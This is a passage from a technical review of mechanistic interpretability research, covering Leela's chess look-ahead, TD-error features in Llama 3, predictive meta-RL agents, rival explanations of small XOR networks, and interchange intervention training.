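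Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that it chose about half the time each. Disrupting the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as would be expected if it weighs the lines against each other. But two separately learned patterns could compete in the same way. Cruz also found some influence from the fifth and seventh moves. The mechanism varied with the type of position, however, and the important attention head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move. Cruz concedes that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

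### Correct lines that Leela doesn't play

Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that the network got wrong, since they saw no reason to expect it to represent the correct line there. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the network often does represent the correct line in such puzzles. They passed the activations of intermediate layers through the network's output stage to see which move each layer favoured. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not.

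They collected 8,648 such "forgotten puzzles" and repeated the tests for look-ahead. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the single connection in layer 12 again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. So the network seems to look ahead in the forgotten puzzles too, but later layers favor another move.

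Sandmann and colleagues noticed that the late layers favoured safe moves, whereas 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice. They shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, using other puzzles to choose the strength of the shift. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This fits their explanation that a learned preference for safety overrides the look-ahead. But on a general set of puzzles, the network with the same shift also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. So the shift does more than remove an override, and some of the gain may come from making the network more aggressive on puzzles that reward aggression.

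A claim that Leela uses look-ahead therefore needs to specify which positions it covers. An accurate description of the look-ahead mechanism would not be enough to predict the network's move in a forgotten puzzle, because the move also depends on what the later layers do.

### Prediction errors in a language model

The final case concerns learning instead of planning. In temporal-difference learning, an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it compares this estimate with what happened. Q-learning, a common version, calculates the error as

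δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The agent then adds αδ to Q(s, a), where α is its learning rate.

Suppose Q(s, a) is 0.2 and the action brings no immediate reward but leads to a state whose best action has a value of 1. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 0.27. A learner that considered only immediate rewards (γ = 0) would get an error of −0.2 and lower its estimate to 0.18.

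Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this error in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. In their first task, the model chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier attempts in its prompt. The model did much better than chance. Q-learning fitted its choices better than a learner that considers only immediate rewards (negative log-likelihood 2,729 versus 2,864, where lower is better).

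The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations to find matching features. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons. The researchers ran the fitted Q-learning agent on the same choices and correlated its errors with every feature in each of the model's 80 blocks. The best match, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58. When rewards or transitions changed halfway through a run, this feature's activation jumped much as the error did.

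A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variance, and other quantities, such as the reward itself, also vary with the error. The researchers therefore also tested whether the feature has a causal role. When they set it to 0 before each choice, the language model earned significantly less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Holding the feature at −10 also weakened the correlations of later features with the Q-values and errors. As a control, they suppressed whichever feature in the same block correlated least with the error, and the model's choices did not become less like Q-learning. This control is fairly weak because a feature that is hardly ever active would also have a low correlation, and suppressing it would do little whatever its role.

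In a second task, the language model predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid. The researchers suppressed four features from different blocks, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the temporal-difference error. This made the predictions significantly worse, while suppressing four poorly correlated features hardly affected them.

In the third task, which had no rewards, the model saw a random walk on a graph and predicted the next node. Temporal-difference learning can be used without rewards to estimate how often each node will come up in the near future. Demircan and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that counts the transitions seen so far. The model's features correlated better with the temporal-difference errors (up to 0.60) than with the surprise at each step computed from those counts (up to 0.18). Suppressing the best-matching feature reduced prediction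 accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Even a perfect predictor would have low accuracy, because the next step of the walk is random.

These experiments support the claim that the language model uses signals resembling prediction errors. They don't show that it runs Q-learning, and Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the model computes the signals or updates its estimates. Suppressing a feature can't test the update rule, because removing any useful signal could impair learning. A more specific test would raise the feature after one action and leave the prompt unchanged. If the feature serves as δ, the model should become more likely to choose that action the next time it reaches the same state, and a larger increase should have a larger effect.

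## Must the network hold only what the reference model holds?

An interchange intervention can show that a network uses the reference model's variables, but the network may also store much more information, as the transcript machine stores the order of the flips. Causal abstraction ignores this extra information, whereas two-way simulation counts it as a difference between the network and the reference model.

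### Two views of surplus memory

The case for ignoring surplus memory is that every explanation has to omit something, and information that never affects the output is a natural choice. For the transcript machine, adding the order of the flips to the explanation wouldn't help predict what the machine does with an ordinary coin.

Mikulik and colleagues have two reasons for a stricter standard. First, they suspect that a network with a separate state for each order of the same flips hasn't fully learned that order is irrelevant. Such a network may answer correctly after the orders it saw in training but treat a new order differently. Second, they hope to sort agents into classes of equivalent machines, so that researchers can safely apply findings about one agent to the rest of its class. The stricter standard suits this aim better because machines that agree on one task may differ on the next.

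Surplus memory can help or hurt when the task changes. Suppose the coin machines must now give the probability that the next two flips are both heads, which is 0.4 after two heads and one tail. If we train a new output rule for the counting machine, an example with heads-tails-heads also trains its answer for the other two orders, since all three lead to the same state. The transcript machine may need an example of each. Suppose instead that each flip tends to repeat the one before. No new output rule can fix the counting machine's predictions, because it doesn't store the last flip, but a new output rule is enough for the transcript machine, which does.

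### A standard agent and a predictive agent

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo and colleagues (2025) suspected that surplus memory mostly hinders an agent, and that agents with more compact memories would generalise better. They compared a standard recurrent agent with one trained to predict what it will observe. Both have a recurrent layer of 256 units, which feeds a bottleneck of 4 to 16 units. A small network uses the bottleneck's output to choose an action and estimate future reward.

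In the standard agent, reward trains every layer. In the predictive agent, reward trains only the small network after the bottleneck. The recurrent layer and the bottleneck learn by predicting the next observation and reward. The bottleneck's activations describe a probability distribution qₜ, and training minimises

−log p(next observation and reward) + 0.01 × KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

averaged over samples from qₜ. The second term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the previous one, so it discourages the bottleneck from changing more than its predictions require.

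The researchers chose six kinds of task for which they could compute the ideal agent's belief state:

- **Ordinary bandit.** Two levers have fixed, unknown chances of paying out. The belief state is the number of pulls and the number of rewards for each lever.
- **Dynamic bandit.** Each lever switches at random between two chances of paying out. There are three versions.
- **Tiger.** One door hides a treasure worth 10, and the other hides a tiger that costs the agent 100. Listening costs 1 and indicates the tiger's side with an accuracy of 80% or 70%, depending on the version.
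- **Dynamic Tiger.** The rules are the same, but the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step.
- **Oracle bandit.** The agent has six pulls and eleven levers. One of the first ten levers pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh, the oracle, pays 1 or less, but the amount identifies the best lever. For example, 0.3 means lever 3.
- **Latent goal cart.** The agent drives a cart along a track to a hidden goal at +1 or −1, and its only clue is a noisy measure of the distance.

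Both agents came close to the best achievable return on most tasks, but only the predictive agent did so on the oracle bandit and on the dynamic Tiger with 70% accuracy. In the oracle bandit, the standard agent learned to pull the oracle lever first but didn't consistently use what it revealed.

Kuo and colleagues then fitted maps between each agent's states and the belief states in both directions. They largely followed Mikulik and colleagues' procedure, but used histories generated by the Bayes-optimal agent rather than the trained network. They regard this as a more stringent test, and it does ensure that both agents process the same kind of history. But optimal play can be very repetitive. In the oracle bandit, the ideal agent pulls the oracle once and the best lever five times, so the test covers only ten different histories.

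### Errors in both directions

The next table gives the state dissimilarities for the ordinary bandit after training, in units of 0.01.

| Layer and agent | Network to reference | Reference to network |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layer, standard agent | 1.19 | 11.43 |
| Recurrent layer, predictive agent | 0.71 | 21.37 |
| Bottleneck, standard agent | 5.41 | 5.38 |
| Bottleneck, predictive agent | 1.77 | 0.81 |

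The predictive agent's bottleneck had much lower errors than the standard agent's in both directions. But the predictive agent's recurrent layer had the highest reference-to-network error in the table, so predictive training evidently didn't make the whole memory compact.

The agent carries the recurrent layer's state from one step to the next, and the bottleneck doesn't feed back into that layer. Two histories could produce the same bottleneck activations but different recurrent states, and so lead to different bottleneck activations later. The low errors therefore show that the recurrent layer passes on something close to the belief state, but not that the agent as a state machine is equivalent to the ideal agent.

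The bottleneck results for seven other versions of the tasks are less one-sided. They are in the same units.

| Task | Network to reference, standard | Network to reference, predictive | Reference to network, standard | Reference to network, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic bandit, identical levers | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Dynamic bandit, different payoffs | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
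| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Latent goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

In the first five rows, a map could recover the beliefs from the standard agent's bottleneck at least as accurately as from the predictive agent's. Kuo and colleagues write in a caption that the predictive bottleneck had the lowest dissimilarities in both directions across the dynamic bandits, but their values contradict this. The predictive agent has a consistent advantage only in the reference-to-network direction.

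Some of the memory that the test treats as surplus may also be useful. In the oracle bandit, the ideal agent's belief stops changing after the first pull. With only ten histories, the one thing a network can store beyond the belief is how many pulls it has made. This count helps the standard agent, which learns to estimate the reward still to come. With the paper's discount of 0.95 per step, five more pulls of the best lever are worth 22.6 and a single pull is worth 5, but the belief state is the same in both cases. The standard agent's error of 51.29 may therefore largely reflect a pull count that it uses to estimate value. Reward can't train the predictive agent's bottleneck to store this count, because reward affects only the layers after the bottleneck. The test would be fairer if the reference model's state included the number of remaining pulls.

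### Do the errors share a scale?

The errors of 1.19 and 11.43 are on different scales, so we can't conclude from them that the standard agent's recurrent layer is about ten times worse in one direction than in the other. Mikulik and colleagues whitened both sets of states, which put the errors they reported for the two directions on the same scale, so those errors can be compared this way.

Kuo and colleagues report plain mean squared errors and don't describe any whitening. In the ordinary bandit, the network-to-reference map predicts counts that can reach 40, while the reverse map predicts 256 activations between −1 and 1. An error of 0.0119 in raw counts would mean that the first map typically missed by about a tenth of a pull. That seems too accurate, so the researchers may have rescaled the counts first. The paper doesn't show that the two errors share a scale, and their ratio doesn't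 measure surplus memory.

Comparisons between the two agents are safer in the network-to-reference direction, because both maps have the same target. In the other direction, each map predicts its own agent's activations, so the error depends on their scale. If we halved all the activations in a bottleneck and doubled the weights applied to them, the agent would behave exactly as before, but its reference-to-network error would fall to a quarter. Scale alone could explain the difference between the errors of 5.38 and 0.81 if the standard agent's bottleneck activations varied 2.6 times as much as the predictive agent's. This is quite possible, since only the predictive agent has a penalty on changes in its bottleneck. Dividing each error by the variance of its target would remove the problem.

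The two studies also differ in how much surplus they can detect. Mikulik and colleagues reported state errors for only the leading principal components of the network's state, but Kuo and colleagues describe no such reduction. This may be why Mikulik and colleagues found low state errors in the reference-to-network direction and had to infer surplus memory from bad outputs, whereas Kuo and colleagues directly measured high state errors in the recurrent layers.

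### Why decoding was not enough

Kuo and colleagues argue that decoding alone can't establish equivalence, and their main evidence comes from untrained networks. In the ordinary bandit, the recurrent layers of both agents had a low network-to-reference state error before training. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to the reservoir effect, which lets a powerful enough map recover the beliefs even though the agent has learned nothing about the task.

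This is a good argument against relying on a flexible decoder, but a weaker one against more careful uses of probes, such as Hennig and colleagues' comparison of linear probes before and after training. A better reason not to rely on decoding alone is that no decoder of the belief state, however simple, can detect surplus, so a probe for the head count can't distinguish the transcript machine from the counting machine.

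Kuo and colleagues say that decoding measures only correlations, whereas they consider simulation a test of computational relevance. But the reference-to-network state error, like decoding, comes from a regression on recorded states. It can show that a layer contains more than the belief, but not whether the agent uses the extra information. Only the output dissimilarity requires running one machine from a state calculated from the other machine's state.

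### Does surplus memory hurt generalisation?

Kuo and colleagues tested whether the agent with the more compact bottleneck also coped better with changed tasks. They trained agents on the dynamic Tiger task with observations that were 70% accurate, then tested them without further training on observations that were 80% accurate, which a good agent should trust more. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94, compared with −25.56 for the standard agent.

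However, the agents' performance differed before the task changed. The dynamic Tiger with 70% accuracy is one of the two tasks on which the standard agent originally fell short of the best return, so some of the gap on the new task was probably there already. A test that began with a task both agents had mastered would be more informative.

The predictive agent's score also doesn't show by itself that the agent tracked the tiger well. Episodes lasted 30 to 40 steps. If the researchers discounted these returns by a factor of 0.95 per step, as they did when they defined the task, an agent that always listened and never opened a door would get −15.7 over 30 steps and −17.4 over 40. The standard agent did worse than this, presumably because it sometimes opened the tiger's door.

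In a second test, the researchers trained agents on oracle bandits whose best lever was always one of the first five, then continued training with the best lever among the next five. The predictive agent learned the new version significantly faster than the standard agent. But the standard agent also struggled with the original oracle bandit, so it may be slow to learn this kind of task in general.

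Even if the gap in generalisation is real, compactness may not be the cause, because the two agents had different training objectives. The predictive agent learned from every observation and reward it had to predict, while only the reward signal shaped the standard agent's memory. Prediction could therefore help by making an agent retain more useful information. *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023) similarly describes additional training objectives as a way to preserve information that may be relevant for learning, and notes that predictive ones may also aid transfer to new tasks.

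Theory also gives little reason to expect prediction alone to remove information that the reference model doesn't hold. *ContraBAR* (Choshen and Tamar, 2023) proves that a related objective, contrastive predictive coding, produces representations sufficient for Bayes-optimal behaviour. Such representations can still contain surplus information, because a full transcript of the history is sufficient too.

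### What the ablations can tell

Kuo and colleagues also trained two altered versions of the predictive agent. One had no penalty on changes in the bottleneck. They trained the other's recurrent layer and bottleneck on reward as well as prediction. The table gives the bottleneck's state dissimilarities on four tasks, in units of 0.01. The network-to-reference error is before the slash and the reference-to-network error is after it.

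| Task | Predictive agent | Without the penalty | With reward training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit | 1.77 / 0.81 | 4.21 / 1.02 | 1.16 / 0.73 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical levers | 0.21 / 1.09 | 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.22 / 1.43 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.08 / 2.33 | 24.40 / 2.64 | 0.23 / 4.18 |
| Latent goal cart | 0.24 / 13.16 | 1.75 / 3.22 | 0.30 / 20.90 |

The researchers conclude that the penalty may help to produce compact, belief-like representations. The errors support "belief-like" better than "compact". Removing the penalty always raised the network-to-reference error, meaning the map recovered the beliefs less accurately. If the penalty had mainly been keeping out surplus information, removing it should have raised the reference-to-network error most. Instead, that error rose slightly on two tasks and fell by more than half on the other two, although a change in the scale of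 the activations could be partly responsible.

Adding reward training made no consistent difference. Kuo and colleagues infer that prediction accounts for most of the improvement over the standard agent. That is reasonable for how well the bottleneck matches the beliefs, but they report no generalisation tests for the altered agents, so we can't tell from the ablations whether a more compact agent generalises better.

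The researchers also varied the size of the bottleneck in the oracle bandit, from 1 unit to 32. With 1 or 2 units, the predictive agent performed badly and all its dissimilarities were high. With more units, the dissimilarities stayed low, even at 32, so the agent didn't use the extra capacity to store surplus information. The poor results with the smallest bottlenecks are consistent with a warning from Mikulik and colleagues that regularising a network too strongly can leave it unable to represent all the states the ideal agent needs.

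To isolate compactness, a researcher could train agents on the same objective and vary only how much surplus they keep. A simpler experiment would use one agent and two histories that lead to the same belief. The researcher would replace the recurrent state from one history with the state from the other, then let the agent continue on both the original task and the changed one. If the swap affects the agent's behavior only on the changed task, the agent uses the surplus only on that task. The transcript machine would show this pattern. Replacing heads-tails-heads with heads-heads-tails changes none of its predictions for an ordinary coin, but it would change them if the machine had a new output rule for a coin that tends to repeat itself.

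## Can different reference models pass the same test?

Researchers usually test a network against one or a few reference models. If the network passes, other models that nobody tried might have passed too. For example, when Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms on Alpaca, two scored almost equally well.

A wider test can sometimes separate the candidates. Suppose one reference model counts every coin flip and another counts only the latest ten. They give the same predictions for every swap between sequences of up to ten flips, so a network that matches one on those swaps also matches the other. But after one tail and then ten heads, the first model predicts heads with probability 11/13, or about 0.85, while the second predicts 11/12, or about 0.92. The choice is harder when several models still pass after the researcher has tried every possible input.

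### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for different reference models that pass the same test, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

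They examined two strategies for explaining a network. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit is a part of the network that still gives the right answers after the researcher removes everything else. To interpret it, the researcher assigns each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the neuron's activations. The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then use interchange interventions to look for neurons that play the roles of its variables.

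The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each had 535.8 interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total. In the algorithm-first search, the researchers tried only two algorithms but found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but only up to four gates. This may be because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity.

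These numbers are large partly because XOR has only four inputs, so an interchange test checks an algorithm on only 16 ordered pairs. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They counted only circuits in that network, so we don't know how many algorithms would pass interchange interventions in a network of that size.

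### Where the alternatives come from

Some of the alternatives are the same algorithm in different notation. Méloux and colleagues list all the perfect alignments for another XOR network and find that they belong to four of 56 candidate formulas. One computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", then checks that both results are true. Another computes "both A and B" and "neither A nor B", then checks that both results are false. These two formulas fit the same neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. The other two only add a redundant step. It seems fair to treat all four as one algorithm, as many people would treat the counting machine and the averaging machine.

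Other alternatives arise because the researchers allowed each variable only two values. The cut-offs they report for one neuron imply that its activation is high when neither input is 1, intermediate when one input is 1, and low when both are. The neuron is a "not both" gate if the cut-off is between low and intermediate, and a "neither" gate if it is between intermediate and high. Both descriptions are correct because each merges two of the three values in a finer description, in which the neuron represents the number of inputs that are 1.

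These examples support the reply that several descriptions of a network can be true at different levels. The reply works less well for the two algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tried on their main example. One computes "A or B" and "not both" and checks whether both are true, while the other computes "only A" and "only B" and checks whether either is true.

| A, B | A or B | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
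|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"A or B" and "not both" have the same values for 0, 1 as for 1, 0, but they distinguish 0, 0 from 1, 1. "Only A" and "only B" distinguish 0, 1 from 1, 0, but not 0, 0 from 1, 1. No function can therefore translate either algorithm's variables into the other's. Since both algorithms passed, the network's hidden neurons must make both distinctions. Each pass is good evidence that swapping certain neurons has the effects that the algorithm predicts, but it can't support the claim that the network uses this algorithm instead of the other one.

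One way to rule out some reference models is to count it against a model when the network's state contains information that the model's variables don't capture, as two-way simulation does. This counts against both algorithms here, because neither one's variables describe the whole state of this network. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation should include a justification for leaving out any parts of the network. They don't expect a preference for simple explanations to be enough, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also consider accepting more than one explanation, since an explanation can be useful for predicting and controlling a network even if others also fit.

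### Can similarity scores find the right architecture?

Neuroscientists often compare brain recordings with several artificial networks and favour the one that predicts the recordings best. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) checked this practice in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew. If the method works, the candidate with the same architecture should predict that network's activity best.

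The six candidates were three convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image), a recurrent network, a transformer, and a "mixer" built from fully connected layers. In all but one case, the matching candidate had the same architecture as the target but different starting weights. The researchers showed the target and each candidate 3,200 images of synthetic objects. They then used linear regression to predict the activations of 3,000 target units from each candidate, and used CKA to compare the networks' layers.

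With linear regression, the right architecture had the highest score for most target layers, but a wrong one scored higher in several layers of three targets. Some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, best matched the recurrent candidate. A neuroscientist who relied on this result would have wrongly inferred recurrent connections. With CKA, the right architecture always scored highest, though sometimes narrowly. The margin was larger when the researchers used all of the target's units.

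The candidate models are unlikely to include the exact architecture of a brain, so Han and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify a general type of architecture. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, none of which was among the candidates. Across the three targets, the two types' scores did not differ significantly in 15 layers with CKA and in 10 layers with regression.

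These conditions were favourable because there was no measurement noise and, in the main experiment, the candidates included the right answer. However, a researcher could misidentify a network's architecture and still identify its algorithm, because a feedforward network can do in successive layers what a recurrent network does in successive steps.

The regression scores may also have little room for improvement. AlexNet, one of the convolutional networks, predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex at least as well as it predicted another AlexNet. A better score would therefore be weak evidence that a model is built like the brain.

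Han and colleagues found that natural images separated the architectures better than textures and noise did, although the texture set contained only 135 images. They suggest designing stimuli to which particular architectures should respond differently. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports that models of a simulated zebrafish had state-of-the-art accuracy on ordinary test data but failed on unfamiliar kinds of stimuli. Building in knowledge of the circuit's structure was enough to recover the mechanism.

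### Telling a clock from a pizza

Researchers may be able to tell apart two algorithms that both give perfect answers by writing down what each implies about a network's internal workings. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks that add numbers modulo 59. The clock and pizza algorithms both place the numbers on circles, so finding a circle doesn't show which algorithm a network uses.

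The two methods give different logits to each possible answer c. For inputs a and b, on a circle that turns by an angle w from each number to the next, the logits are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas usually give the highest score to the correct sum. The pizza formula's extra factor comes from averaging the points for a and b. On a 12-hour clock face, the average of 5 and 7 is near the rim, and the factor is 0.87. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre and the factor is 0. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the pizza formula gives both pairs the same scores, even though 1 and 7 sum to 8 and 2 and 8 sum to 10. Trained networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one can be close together on another.

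Zhong and colleagues fitted the clock and pizza formulas to a network whose attention weights they had fixed at a constant. After they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained 75%. A researcher who had thought only of the clock formula might well have considered 75% a success.

"The Clock and the Pizza" measures whether a small change to either input's embedding has the same effect on the output. This is true of the pizza algorithm but not the clock algorithm. The average similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in one with ordinary attention. As attention strength increased, the trained networks switched from the pizza to the clock.

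Many networks fit neither description. By the researchers' criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues left the other arrangements for later work.

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are one algorithm. They re-examine a pizza network and find that, after they relabel the inputs, its neurons look identical to the simple neurons in their theory. But predicting how a damaged network will fail still requires knowing which of the two it is. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each network to a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between a and b, as its formula predicts, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

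### Explanations that predict new cases

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that naive accounts of computation are trivial, because a contrived enough mapping can match a physical system to almost any algorithm. David Chalmers proposed that a system implements an algorithm only if its parts also have the same causal relations as the parts of the algorithm.

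Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make this requirement precise in their paper on computational explanation. Under their principle of "no computation without abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after the system is redescribed in new variables. They acknowledge that this principle alone doesn't prevent triviality. If any redescription is allowed, then under mild assumptions a network implements every algorithm for the task it solves.

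They use generalisation to decide between the remaining explanations. Suppose a child has learned the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she uses the stepwise algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the final step compares the results for the two pairs in the same way whatever the pictures show. If she has memorised the answers for shapes and faces, we have no reason to expect her to succeed with arrows.

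Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that this works for language models. Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate the variables a model uses for a task, and found that these variables helped predict its behaviour on altered versions of the task. In a task like Alpaca's, the prices might be changed to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. If the model compares the new prices in the same way as the old ones, its answer should still be correct.

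This approach can decide between two reference models only if they make different predictions for some new case. XOR on two binary inputs has no new cases, so the approach can't decide between the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found. Their result is also less worrying for this reason, because nobody needs to choose between those explanations to predict the network's outputs. The choice could still matter if someone trained the network further, since networks that give the same outputs may learn differently.

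### Different algorithms for different inputs

A network may also use different algorithms for different inputs, so that each candidate reference model is partly right. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explored this with GPT-2 small, an early language model that they fine-tuned to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10.

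A distributed alignment search for single numbers and partial sums in each of the 12 layers found that the three numbers, X, Y and Z, were still separate up to layer 4 and that the network had the total by layer 11. Between those layers, reference models with a variable for X + Y or for Z fitted best, but only for some of the swaps.

Their solution is to divide the inputs among several reference models:

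1. For each model and each pair of inputs, check whether swapping the model's variable gives the right output, with each input serving once as the base and once as the source.
2. For each model, collect as many inputs as possible while keeping the IIA among them above a chosen threshold.
3. Assign the largest group to its model, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
4. Assign any leftover inputs to a trivial model that claims only that the network computes the answer.

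The trivial model always passes but explains nothing, so Pîslar and colleagues measure the strength of a hypothesis by the share of inputs assigned to the other models. They tested this on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When they required perfect IIA in layer 10, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. With a threshold of 0.8, single models covered all the inputs.

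The combined models describe the network more accurately, but they don't reduce the number of explanations that pass. If anything, they increase it, because a researcher can now vary how the inputs are divided as well as the algorithms. The method groups inputs using the results of the swaps and doesn't produce a rule for assigning a new input to a group. A more convincing test would fit such a rule on some of the inputs and check it on the others.

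### Checking the tests on networks with known computation

Researchers can tell whether a test gives the right result only if they know how the network computes its answers, so they also build networks whose computation they know. For instance, the compiler Tracr translates a program directly into the weights of a transformer. Since the compiler assigns each variable a location, a researcher can check whether a test finds it there. But compiled networks are tidier than trained ones, which often spread a variable over neurons that also have other functions.

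Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a way to *train* a network to follow a reference model, which they call interchange intervention training. The researcher chooses which neurons Y should hold the variable Z, swaps their activations between two runs, and adjusts the network's weights until its output matches the reference model's output after the same swap. In distributed alignment search, by contrast, the weights stay fixed. For a network N and a reference model A, the training minimises

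Σ Loss(A[Z ← Z(source)](base), N[Y ← Y(source)](base))

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs. If the loss is 0 for all pairs, the reference model is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network.

A small network that computes whether two inputs, a and b, are both 1 shows how this training differs from ordinary training. One hidden unit holds 0.45a + 0.05b, the other holds 0.05a + 0.5b, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. It is right for all four inputs. Suppose the first unit should hold a, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing the first unit's value with its value from the source should have the same effect as setting both inputs to 1, but the sum is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an IIA of 81.25%. A single step of the new training raises the IIA to 100% without changing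 any of the network's outputs when nothing is swapped.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on an image task. The network is given four handwritten digits in a square, and the top-left digit indicates which of the other three to report. In the test images, certain digits appear in positions where they never appeared during training. The table gives the results on these images.

| Training method | Correct answers | IIA |
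|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary training, plus predicting all four digits from the chosen neurons | 0% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary training, plus extra images made by exchanging digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention training, plus predicting all four digits | 96.0% | 96.6% |

On its training images, the ordinary network was right 99.1% of the time and had an IIA of 88.8%. A researcher who used only those images would have found decent support for a reference model that fails completely on the test images. Training the network to make the digits readable didn't help by itself, which is further evidence that information can be readable without affecting behaviour in the right way.

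Such networks could also be used to test other methods. Geiger and colleagues trained some BERT networks on a language-inference task with extra examples and others with interchange interventions. Both kinds answered almost perfectly, so a test of behaviour can't distinguish them. But the networks trained on extra examples had a very low IIA at the chosen location, while the others reached nearly 100% in the later layers. A good test of structure should therefore distinguish the two kinds at that location.

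Networks trained this way resemble ordinary ones more than compiled networks do, because they have standard architectures and learn by gradient descent. InterpBench, a collection of transformers for evaluating interpretability methods, uses a version of this training. The main difference from ordinary networks is that the researcher decides where each variable goes. Geiger and colleagues later studied equality networks in which the variables appeared only after they rotated the activations. A method that finds variables in a chosen block of neurons could therefore fail on an ordinary network. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also includes ordinary language models, but nobody knows their full computation.

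The training doesn't always succeed, either. In a grid-navigation task, the best network had an IIA of only 8.5% on routes of a new length. A researcher should therefore measure how well a network follows its reference model before using that network to judge a test.

A perfect score would show that the intended algorithm is present, but other algorithms may pass the same test. Suppose someone trains a network to compute XOR from "A or B" and "not both", and a test indicates that it uses "only A" and "only B". That result could be correct, so before calling it a false positive, the researcher would have to show that the second algorithm fails under every alignment the test allows.
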